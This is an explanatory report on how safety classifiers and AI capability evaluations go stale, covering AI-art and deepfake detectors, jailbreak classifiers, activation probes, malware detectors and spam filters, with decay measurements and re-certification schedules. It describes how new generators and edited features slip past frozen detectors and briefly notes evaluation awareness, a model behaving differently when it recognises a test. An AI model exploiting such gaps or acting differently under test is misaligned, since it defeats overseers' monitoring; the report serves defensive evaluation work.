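# How fast safety classifiers and AI evaluations go stale, and when to re-certify them

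## What it means for a classifier or an evaluation to go stale

A safety classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, detectors of AI-generated images and filters that screen requests to a chatbot. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers usually validate a classifier or evaluation once, before use, and then rely on it for months or years. In that time attackers change their methods, ordinary users change their habits, and developers replace the AI models. A classifier or evaluation is stale when its validated performance, or the validated meaning of its results, no longer holds for what people now use it on.

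Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) show classifiers going stale in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five detectors to tell AI-generated art from human paintings, using images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and then made no further changes to the detectors. The best detector missed about 60 of 20,000 new images from those two generators. It missed 4,324 of 10,000 images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which the researchers had prompted with descriptions of real paintings to keep subject and style comparable. This happened without anyone tampering with the detector or studying its weaknesses, so someone who wants to pass off a synthetic picture as human work need only use a newer public tool.

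### From a score to a decision

Like most classifiers, this detector gives each item a score. Its scores range from 0 to 1 and rise with the estimated chance that an image is AI-generated. The detector flags images that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Thakur and colleagues tried 99 thresholds on a separate set of images, chose the one that best balanced the two kinds of error (0.50), and kept it fixed from then on. The counts below treat AI-generated images as the harmful items.

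| | Familiar generators | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images in the test | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| of which missed | about 60 | 4,324 |
| Human paintings in the test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| of which wrongly flagged | about 32 | about 19 |
| False negative rate | 0.3% | 43.2% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AUC | 0.9999 | 0.966 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Many papers report recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of harmful items caught, or 100% minus the false negative rate. AUC, which doesn't involve a threshold, is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

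That explains the odd last row. The detector still scored a new AI image above a human painting about 97 times in 100, so it had kept most of its ability to rank them. But the new images' scores had dropped, and many were now below the 0.50 threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch many of these images but also cause more false alarms. The operator would first have to know that something was wrong, and Thakur and colleagues realistically assume that the operator has no labelled images from the new generator.

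Checking the flagged items more closely would not help much either. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are AI-generated. The detector would flag about 100 AI images and 32 paintings if all the fakes came from familiar generators, but about 57 AI images and 19 paintings if they all came from the newer one. About three in four flags are correct in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only flagged items would see no drop in quality and may well take the shorter queue as good news. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, also depends heavily on how common harmful items are. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of phishing websites, demonstrates this by varying the proportion. Precision on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

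### Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores the results, often to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. A rule-out evaluation aims to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

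The reasoning is that any model able to do the dangerous thing could also do these easier tasks, so a model that cannot do them cannot do the dangerous thing either. A low score supports that conclusion only if the tasks are in fact easier and the testers drew out the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a developer's report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a limited model or limited effort by the testers. A high score removes one reason for believing that the model is safe, and somebody then has to find another, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

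### Four causes

**The harmful material changes.** This affects every classifier that screens content, from malware scanners to jailbreak classifiers. A jailbreak classifier is a separate model that screens text going into or out of an AI system for attempts to get past its safety rules. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained one on a month of data and did not update it; its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a commercial filter, distinguishes new disguises for familiar requests from new categories of harm. Fixing the first takes more examples, while fixing the second may take a new rule about what to block.

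**The harmless traffic changes.** Changes in legitimate use also affect these classifiers and could raise their false alarm rates. Piet and colleagues note that people ask chatbots for different things as they grow used to them, and *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) attributes the ageing of malware detectors to changes in both ordinary and malicious apps. Measured false alarm rates have mostly held steady, however. In tests on *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of a million Android apps, the best detector's false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the years, while it missed far more malware. On present evidence, changes in harmless traffic do less harm than new attacks, though false alarms still matter to an operator who blocks legitimate users at scale.

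**The guarded model changes.** This mainly affects activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A filter that reads only text is easier to reuse with a new model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the guarded model. In the worst of 18 cases, the probe flagged 15.12% after the update. They say a probe "fails closed" when its false positive rate at least doubles after an update, and "fails open" when the rate drops by half or more. Evaluation results also apply to a specific model, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to name the exact version tested.

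**The tested models become too capable for the test.** This happens only to evaluations. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, near its ceiling, that it cannot distinguish them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment by a nonprofit evaluator, notes that Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

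A single event can make classifiers and evaluations stale in several ways. When a developer releases a new version of a chatbot, the probes attached to it read internal activations that differ from those they were trained on, the old capability results describe a model no longer in service, and attackers start looking for jailbreaks that work on the new version.

### Gradual decay and sudden failure

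Drift is a change over time in the inputs a classifier receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. It does not always make a classifier or evaluation stale. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), an early study of forecasting models for weather, hospitals, airlines and share prices, found that 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse with age. But a few performed almost as well for years while their data drifted.

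Where decay is gradual, a half-life is a tempting summary. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) ran unchanged detectors on images that people had posted on the social network X. One of them, RINE, caught 74.7% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 and 39.3% of those from late 2025, while false alarms stayed fairly level. If a detector loses the same fraction of its catch rate in every period, then

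catch rate after time *t* = starting catch rate × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life. Over the two and a half years between those periods, RINE's figures give *h* = 2.5 × ln 2 / ln(74.7/39.3), or about 2.7 years.

The formula assumes steady loss, but many failures don't follow that pattern. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most did no better than guessing, and five caught fewer than 1% of the generated images. LTD, a detector published in 2026, flagged 3.7% of the generated images and 3.7% of the real photographs, so its flags carried no information. After retraining on a small part of the new material, it caught 97.8% of the generated images but wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the real photographs. Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG, and JPEG compression can erase the faint traces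 that some detectors rely on, so the new generators may not explain all of the failures. Still, LTD failed the test in the same year it was published, so its age in months would have been almost no help in predicting the failure.

A half-life can mislead when a classifier loses much of its performance at once rather than steadily. Haque and colleagues trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one missed 1.7% of malware from those years and 50.5% of malware from 2016 and 2017, with a sharp drop in performance between 2016 and 2017. Fitting a half-life to these two figures gives roughly two and a half years, which implies that the detector would catch about 15% of malware from 2018 to 2025. It caught 36%, as most of the loss had come early and the curve then flattened. AUT (area under time), a classifier's average performance over successive test periods on a scale from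 0 to 1, has a similar problem because two detectors can have the same average even if one slipped a little each month and the other collapsed halfway through.

Even RINE's smooth decline may be made of steps. If a detector always catches 75% of images from older generators and 5% from newer ones, its overall catch rate drops to 39% once newer generators supply about half of the fakes. The half-life would then measure how quickly people adopt new generators, and it would change whenever a popular one came out.

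A model can fail suddenly without any visible event. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, yet some of their models broke down after long periods of good performance. One neural network started to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that drift can also recur. Abrupt drift is the easiest kind to detect, while gradual and recurring drift need more elaborate methods. If old attacks can come back, a fresh test should include some of them alongside the new ones.

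### Lost accuracy and lost meaning

All the classifiers above became less accurate at the job they were built for. Evaluations more often go stale because their scores no longer support the conclusions that people drew from them, even though the graders still mark every answer correctly and a second run gives the same score.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. Anthropic argued that the risk from the model automating research was very low because the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. A low score on the autonomy tests would have supported this argument. But according to METR, most of those tests were saturated, and Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their judgement may have been sound, but the survey is thin support for a claim on which the company's whole assessment of this risk depended. Outsiders also have a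 much harder time checking an opinion survey than a test.

An evaluation can lose meaning through saturation or through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. A model that recognizes this may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A classifier's certificate can lose meaning too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues that the benchmarks for safety filters are largely fixed and do not grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a filter can keep its high score on an old benchmark while new attacks get through. Shire and Kim found a similar problem with AUC, which changed by at most 0.0058 in any of their 18 cases. Someone who checked only AUC would have approved a probe that was flagging fifteen times as many harmless prompts as intended.

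Lost accuracy and saturation need different remedies. Testing on a fresh, correctly labelled sample will reveal lost accuracy, and retraining or a new threshold may restore it. Rerunning a saturated test will only produce another high score, so its owner needs harder tasks or a different kind of evidence.

### Re-certification

Re-certification is a new test of a classifier or evaluation against stated criteria, after which its owner renews, repairs or withdraws it. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems, treats degradation after deployment as expected and common, and argues for repeated checks instead of a single validation. It also warns that the correct labels these checks depend on are often late or biased.

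To schedule re-certification, an operator has to know how much error is tolerable, how fast the classifier or evaluation has been decaying, and how long it takes to collect trustworthy labels and make a repair. For an evaluation, the equivalent of the decay rate is how quickly new models are approaching the score at which the conclusion fails. At RINE's half-life of 2.7 years, a detector loses a tenth of its catch rate in about five months. An operator who can accept at most that much loss, and who needs two months to label new images and retrain, has to start the next test by the third month. The operator also needs a list of events that require re-certification regardless of the schedule. The release of a popular new image generator belongs on it, since a half-life estimated before the release cannot show how well the detector will do on the new images.

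## Measuring decay over time: malware detectors and spam filters

Setting a re-certification schedule requires a decay rate, and some of the most careful work on measuring one comes from researchers who study Android malware. Their data are unusually good. AndroZoo, a public archive, holds more than 25 million dated Android apps, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, supplies the verdicts that researchers use as labels. Researchers can, for example, train a detector using only data available by 2014, then test it on apps from each later month.

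### How to draw a decay curve

To measure decay, researchers train a detector only on items from before a cut-off date, set its threshold, and change nothing afterwards. They then group the later items into successive periods, usually months, and score the detector on each period separately. The decay curve is the sequence of these scores over time.

Malware researchers mostly score each period by F1, which combines precision and recall:

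F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that catches 90% of malware (recall) but is right about only 10% of its flags (precision) has an F1 of 0.18.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) set out three rules that most later malware studies follow. Every training item must be older than every test item. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless items must come from the same dates. The share of harmful items in the test must be close to the share in real use.

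The rule about matching dates is the easiest to break by accident, because people often collect malware from one place and ordinary apps from another. If the malware is older, a detector can do well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting an Android function that did not exist when the malware was written. Breaking the rule can raise or lower a detector's score. It raised the F1 of one well-known detector, Drebin, from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 experiments, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 when Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on more data in the extended version of *TESSERACT*.

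The share of harmful items matters because F1 penalizes false alarms, and a test with fewer harmless items produces fewer of them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 correctly and 5 wrongly, and the same detector's F1 rises to 0.89. Pendlebury and colleagues found a far bigger effect with the detector MaMaDroid. When trained mostly on malware, it had an F1 of 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on a test with 90%. They chose 10% as a rough middle of the estimates for Android, which ranged from 6% to about 19%.

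Recent decay is hard to measure because antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. This is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in December 2016. A curve with trustworthy labels therefore stops well before the present, and the most recent months, which matter most to someone renewing a certificate, have the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues also excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many of the hard cases, so real performance may be worse than the curves show.

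### What a random split hides

Researchers usually shuffle the data before testing a classifier. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the shuffled items into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. This estimates future performance well if future data resembles past data.

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code. Shuffling a collection that spans several years puts a few members of nearly every family into the training set, including families that didn't exist when the detector would have gone into service. At test time the detector only has to recognize relatives of malware in its training set.

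The table gives F1 scores for detectors trained and tested both ways, with 10% malware throughout. In the time-ordered tests, the training apps all date from 2014.

| Study | Detector | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues, 129,728 apps, 2014–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues, 259,230 apps, 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
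| | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Drebin is a simple linear classifier that uses an app's permissions, function calls and similar features. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network, and MaMaDroid models which functions call which. Both papers report a loss of "up to 50%". That fits the absolute drops in score, which reach 0.51 and 0.48, but MaMaDroid lost 61% of its starting score.

A shuffled test is still useful because it estimates how well the detector would do if nothing changed. The gap between the shuffled and time-ordered scores roughly measures the damage from drift. But a developer who reports only the shuffled score is giving something close to a best case.

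### One number for a whole curve

To compare detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues reduced each curve to its area under time, or AUT. If the scores in *N* successive periods are *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), then

AUT = [(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + (*s*₂ + *s*₃)/2 + … + (*s*ₙ₋₁ + *s*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1).

Each term is the area of the trapezoid under the curve between two neighbouring periods, and dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. For example, monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 give trapezoids of 0.85, 0.75, 0.675 and 0.625. These add up to 2.90, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.725. The plain average of the five scores is slightly different, at 0.73, because the AUT gives the first and last months half weight.

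An AUT does not show when performance declined, so a reader also needs the scores for shorter periods. Kan and colleagues left Drebin unchanged for four years and got an AUT of 0.50. The yearly figures were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. By quarter, Drebin stayed at 0.74 or 0.75 for the first nine months, then fell to 0.62 and 0.50 in the next two quarters. It dropped to 0.31 early in the third year, rose to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14.

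The quarterly figures are the useful ones for scheduling re-certification. If an operator had required an F1 of at least 0.70, the classifier would have met that minimum for nine months and fallen below it within the next three.

The length of the test can also change which detector looks best. In a two-year test, Pendlebury and colleagues found that the neural network held up better than the older methods. In the four-year test, the network scored higher than Drebin in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) but lower in the third (0.35 against 0.39). The two were almost equal over the whole period, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the general claim that deep learning ages better.

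### How far neglected detectors fall

Most of the loss in these tests comes from missed malware. Over four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones. But false alarms rose from 596 in the first two years to 2,605 in the last two, and precision fell noticeably after month 24. So the steady false alarm rates described earlier are common in this field but not guaranteed.

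Decay is also uneven from year to year. In Haque and colleagues' data, F1 recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 after slumping in 2017 and 2018, then dropped sharply again between 2023 and 2024. An operator who measured the detector in 2018 and again in 2021 could have concluded that it was improving.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher version of the test on 858,859 apps. They trained detectors only on apps from 2013 and tested them on later apps, up to 2025. LightGBM, a standard method, had an average F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025. The standard deviation for 2016–2017 was 0.32, across only two years and five repeated runs, so the 0.40 probably averages tolerable scores in one year with very low scores in the other.

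The AUC in the same test fell from 0.98 to 0.82, then rose to 0.84. As with the art detector, a new threshold might therefore recover some of the loss, but with an AUC of 0.84 it could not restore the original performance.

When Kamol and colleagues gave LightGBM data on each app's behaviour in a test environment and the structure of its code, as well as its declared features, F1 for 2018–2025 rose from 0.36 to 0.48. They also tried Chen and colleagues' method, which picks 400 apps a month for experts to label and then retrains the detector. Its F1 on declared features still fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. Both this dataset and that of Haque and colleagues contain a larger share of malware than most estimates for real use, so F1 scores on both would probably be lower if malware made up a more realistic 10% of apps.

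*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers apps from 2008 to 2020 and compares never retraining a malware detector with two ways of retraining it. It reports accuracy, the share of apps classified correctly, averaged over seven types of classifier. About half the apps are malware, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Apps run on | Features | One training year, no updates | Retrained on all past years | Retrained on last three years |
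|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Declared | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Emulator | Run-time behaviour | 74.3% | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Real phone | Declared | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Real phone | Run-time behaviour | 78.2% | 69.3% | 68.8% |

These averages pool many combinations of training and test years, so they hide the much larger losses of detectors trained on 2008–2011 data. The mix of years may also differ between the columns. With those caveats, retraining on all available data gained one or two points for detectors using declared features, while those using run-time behaviour scored 9 to 14 points lower. One plausible reason is that old examples dilute the new ones. Retraining does not always help, so an operator should test the retrained version before it replaces the old one.

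The same study also tested deliberate evasion by altering an average of four or five declared features per app, chosen to fool a simple stand-in model. Accuracy for the detectors without updates fell from 80.7% to 49.8% on the emulator data and from 86.1% to 59.6% on the real-phone data. Compared with a test in its own training year, a detector tended to lose more accuracy under this attack the older it was relative to the apps. The researchers edited feature lists rather than building working apps, so an actual attacker might do less well. Still, an old detector may be easier to fool on purpose as well as by accident, and a re-certification that uses only ordinary traffic would miss the weakness to deliberate evasion.

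### Two sound datasets, two answers

All of these rates depend on which apps the researchers happened to collect. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran the same five detectors on two Android datasets that leading security conferences had accepted, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both datasets cover 2014–2018 and follow the three TESSERACT rules. The researchers trained the detectors on one year and tested them on the next, then moved both forward a year. The table shows the mean AUT over these tests, followed by the standard deviation. The last column comes from a new dataset they built.

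| Detector | APIGraph, 2014–2018 | Transcendent, 2014–2018 | New data, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.30 ± 0.08 |
| HCC | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |

Every detector's score differs by 0.16 to 0.21 between the two older datasets. Drebin's score fell by 0.21 between its first and second years in the four-year test, so the choice of dataset mattered about as much as a year of decay. Kan and colleagues used the Transcendent apps for that test, so their decay figures come from the dataset with the lower scores.

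Where the apps came from seems to explain much of this. In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps were available on Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. A detector can exploit this difference by learning to recognize an app's source. To measure the effect, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. F1 was 0.90 on a test with the same sources, but 0.08 when they swapped the sources so that the malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps from elsewhere.

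Apparently, unreliable app dates can also hide a detector's decay entirely. Many studies date an app by a timestamp inside its file, which records when someone built it and can be wrong or misleading. Chow and colleagues re-sorted the Transcendent apps by the date on which AndroZoo found them, which for Google Play is typically within five days of publication. They then trained the five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from the following two years. All five decayed through 2017 and the first half of 2018, though they had looked stable when the apps were sorted by file timestamp.

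A detector's score can also depend on the year the test starts from, which the researchers call temporal luck. MalScan, trained on one year of Transcendent and tested on the next, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83 from different starting years. Reporting only the last score would have made it look like a very good detector. The remedy is to repeat the test from several starting dates and report both the mean and the spread, as the table does.

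The number of antivirus products that must agree before an app counts as malware also has an effect. Requiring 15 instead of 4 cuts the malware in AndroZoo to about a third and changes the mix of sources. Dataset size matters too. The researchers calculate that a representative sample needs about 650 malicious apps a month, but the APIGraph and Transcendent datasets average 373 and 439.

The low scores in the last column are hard to interpret because the new dataset has both newer malware and stricter sampling, and either change could account for much of the drop. All its apps come from Google Play and are sorted by publication date. In a follow-up, *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) argue that such discrepancies persist even when datasets meet the accepted requirements for realism, and that this makes it hard to know how good current detectors are.

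### Why signatures age differently

Antivirus products relied on signatures long before they used learned classifiers, and still use both. A signature is a description of known malware that a scanner can check files against. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, which for practical purposes matches only exact copies. Other signatures specify a characteristic sequence of bytes and match any file that contains it. Somebody has to find the malware before writing its signature, so the signature can't protect the earliest victims.

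A malware signature written in 2014 still matches the same file today, but it stops being useful when attackers stop sending that file. They can easily produce a different file with a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine to restore it when it runs. A new encryption key changes most of the bytes in the file without changing what the program does. The file then no longer matches a signature based on its old hash or on a byte sequence from the encrypted part.

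Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, unpacked more than 3,500 samples from three families of PC malware, spanning over five years, and counted pairs of consecutive instructions in the code. The samples' similarity to an early one stayed about the same over time. A classifier retrained on newer samples was hardly more accurate than the original. For these three families, a classifier that reads unpacked code could therefore have worked for years, even as attackers kept replacing the packed files.

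The Android results seem to contradict this because they concern a different kind of change. Singh and colleagues followed malware families that persisted, and warned against generalizing from such a small sample. Android detectors mostly fail because new families replace old ones. Of the 1,380 families that Haque and colleagues identified, only 10 appeared in every year they covered up to 2024. Repacking is enough to defeat many signatures, but a learned classifier is more vulnerable to malware built on new code.

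None of these studies timed individual signatures, and an average lifetime would mainly reflect how often attackers repack their malware. The volume of files is a better indication of the pressure on antivirus companies. Kamol and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.8 million samples processed by VirusTotal each day. Antivirus companies respond by issuing new signatures daily or more often, so an auditor of a signature scanner should first check the date of its last update. A learned classifier needs a fresh test, because even one installed recently may have been trained on old data.

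### Spam and phishing filters

Spam filters face the same kind of opponent, but their decay is much harder to see because large mail providers keep retraining them. Each time a user clicks "report spam" or moves a message out of the spam folder, the provider gets a new label to train on. A chart of the service's accuracy therefore covers many versions of the filter, each used for a short time, and it can stay flat for years even if any single version would fail within months.

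Regular retraining can hide a large amount of decay in a malware detector. Drebin's four-year AUT was 0.50 without updates and 0.79 when Kan and colleagues retrained it every month on all the new apps with their correct labels. An outsider who saw only the retrained detector would not know how much worse it did without updates. The provider may not know either until retraining fails or new labels run out.

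In a 2012 review of early spam research, Singh and colleagues pointed out that the best-known studies built filters that adapt to drift at regular intervals but never measured drift in the spam itself. Such a filter's accuracy measures how well it adapts. To learn how fast a filter decays, a provider has to freeze a copy, run it silently on current mail, and compare its verdicts with those of the live version. With several frozen copies of different ages, the provider could plot a decay curve without waiting years.

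User reports are also poor labels for that comparison. People can report only the spam that reaches their inbox, and they rarely search the spam folder for legitimate mail. Victims of the most successful phishing attacks don't notice them, so they don't report them. If reports fall, the filter may have improved or the attacks may have become more convincing. To find out which, a provider needs a random sample of all mail, checked by people who don't know how the filter classified it. It should also save phishing pages when it first finds them, because they often disappear before they can be used to test a later filter.

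Retraining on a small part of the traffic can improve a classifier substantially, which helps to explain why the constant stream of user reports works as well as it does. Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin each month on only the 1% of new apps whose classification was least certain. Over four years, this took 1,993 labels, compared with 201,490 for full retraining, and achieved nearly half as much improvement. Spam reports are noisier than these labels, so each one will probably improve a mail provider's filter less.

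Language models now let a spammer reword every message at almost no cost. Rewording changes the text but not its purpose, roughly as a packer changes a program's bytes but not its behavior. This should hurt filters that depend on repeated phrases or clumsy grammar more than filters that also weigh the sender's history and the destination of links. This prediction is inferred from how the filters work, not from measured rates. A provider can check it by tracking the miss rate for machine-written messages separately, since a combined rate would change only gradually as such messages became more common.

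### Applying these rates to AI safety classifiers

Decay rates vary widely even among malware detectors. Kan and colleagues tested a detector for Windows programs that had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files that had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and PDF malware evolves more slowly than Android malware because the platforms themselves change more slowly. The PDF test was probably too short to show much drift, and the creators of the Windows dataset deliberately put harder malware into its second year. Since decay varies this much among malware detectors, there is little basis for applying a half-life from one of them to a classifier that screens chatbot requests.

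There are reasons to expect a jailbreak classifier to decay faster. A malware author has to keep a program working after every change, while someone attacking a chatbot only has to rewrite a paragraph and can see at once whether it got through. The definition of harm is also less stable. Singh and colleagues describe spam and malware as cases where the examples change but the concept does not, but an AI company may decide next year to block a kind of request it allows today, which would make some of its old labels wrong. However, the jailbreak classifier that Piet and colleagues left without updates for nine months decayed only mildly compared with Android malware detectors.

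F1 scores transfer especially poorly from malware detectors to AI classifiers, because harmful requests may be far rarer than malware. The detector described earlier catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, it makes 80 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones, and its F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.03. A more informative measure for AI classifiers is the false negative rate plotted over time, with the false positive rate fixed at a level that users will tolerate.

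The methods for avoiding bias do carry over, and the experiment with app stores is probably the most relevant. AI developers can easily end up with harmful prompts written by hired testers and harmless prompts taken from ordinary users. A classifier trained on that mixture may learn to recognize the testers' style, and a test set built the same way would not reveal the problem. Someone judging a laboratory's decay curve should ask where the harmful and harmless prompts came from, how the laboratory dated them, and whether the curve looks similar from other starting dates.

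An operator with no performance history of its own can use the Android results to stress-test its plans. Drebin was steady for nine months, then lost a third of its F1 over the next six. If a safety classifier began a similar drop just after passing an annual review, it would run degraded for months before the next one, unless the operator could detect the drop between reviews.

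## Synthetic-media detectors and new generators

Android malware detectors mostly become less accurate over months, as new families of malware replace old ones. Detectors of AI-made images, video, audio and text face a more abrupt change whenever a new generator (a program that produces synthetic media) comes into use. People can adopt a new generator quickly. *The Synthetic Media Shift* tracked the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, and found that notes about AI-generated pictures and videos often surged after a major release, such as the April 2025 release of GPT-4o's image generation to free accounts.

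### What a detector learns

A detector trained on examples labelled real or synthetic learns whatever separates the two groups in that collection. In images, this includes the generator's "fingerprint", the faint pixel patterns that its method leaves behind. Related generators leave similar fingerprints, so Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, expect a detector trained on one generator to recognize others of the same family but do worse when the method changes. The biggest such change came when diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, displaced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network.

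Language models leave traces in the wording and layout of their text. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had 15 language models rewrite passages from mathematical papers and trained detectors on the results. One detector took the LaTeX source code as input, and another took an image of the typeset passage. The researchers then left one language model at a time out of the training data and tested the detectors on that model's proofs. Compared with training on all the models, the share of these proofs detected fell by 11.0 percentage points for the LaTeX detector and 6.8 points for the image detector. Huang and colleagues suspect that the LaTeX detector had learned coding patterns, such as which of two equivalent symbols a model uses to open a formula. These patterns differ between models and disappear in the typeset version.

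A new generator can reverse the pattern a detector relies on. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector that flags text as AI-written when the transitions between sentences vary unusually widely. It was about 89% accurate in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only 69% with GPT-5, whose transitions seem unusually uniform. Because the detector wrongly flagged only 0.66% of human texts, nearly all of its errors were missed AI text. GPT-5 is older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a model's release date would have been a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect.

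A detector catches less of a new generator's output from the start, but its overall catch rate falls only as fast as people switch to that generator.

### Testing generators in order of release

Pellegrini and colleagues sorted 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divided them into nine groups of four. They trained detectors on the first group and tested them on the second, then trained on both and tested on the third, and so on. Each generator supplied 4,000 training images. They compressed, blurred, resized and cropped the test images in the same way throughout, to imitate how social media alters pictures.

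Performance dropped most when detectors trained on everything up to mid-2022 were first tested on a group with three versions of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It dropped less sharply two groups earlier, on some of the first diffusion models. The detectors recovered once Stable Diffusion was in the training data, and did better on the next group, which included DALL-E 3 and FLUX. The best detector's AUC on upcoming generators averaged 0.94 over the whole sequence, but the failures were unevenly spread across it.

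Newer generators do not necessarily cause detector performance to collapse either. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same images and tested them on 33 generators, 14 of which were released after December 2024. The published averages for all 33 understate the decline because they include the newer generators. Excluding the 21 generators released after June 2024 leaves 12 older ones, whose averages can be calculated.

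| Detector | AUC on 12 older generators | AUC on 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| B-Free | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| RINE | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SPAI | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The changes range from a 12-point loss to a slight gain. The cut-off dates come from the collection used to choose the best version of each detector, not from the training images, so this test is looser than Pellegrini and colleagues' strict sequence. Still, the results are useful evidence to weigh against the near-total failures that Ding and colleagues found when published detectors were tested on generators from 2025 and 2026.

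### How far unchanged detectors fall

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the only source here that covers video, audio and images together. It uses media that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. For each medium, the researchers ran three openly available detectors without retraining and compared the results with the detectors' scores on their original test data.

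| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 45 hours | 56.5 hours | 1,975 images |
| Mean AUC on original tests | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mean AUC on 2024 material | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
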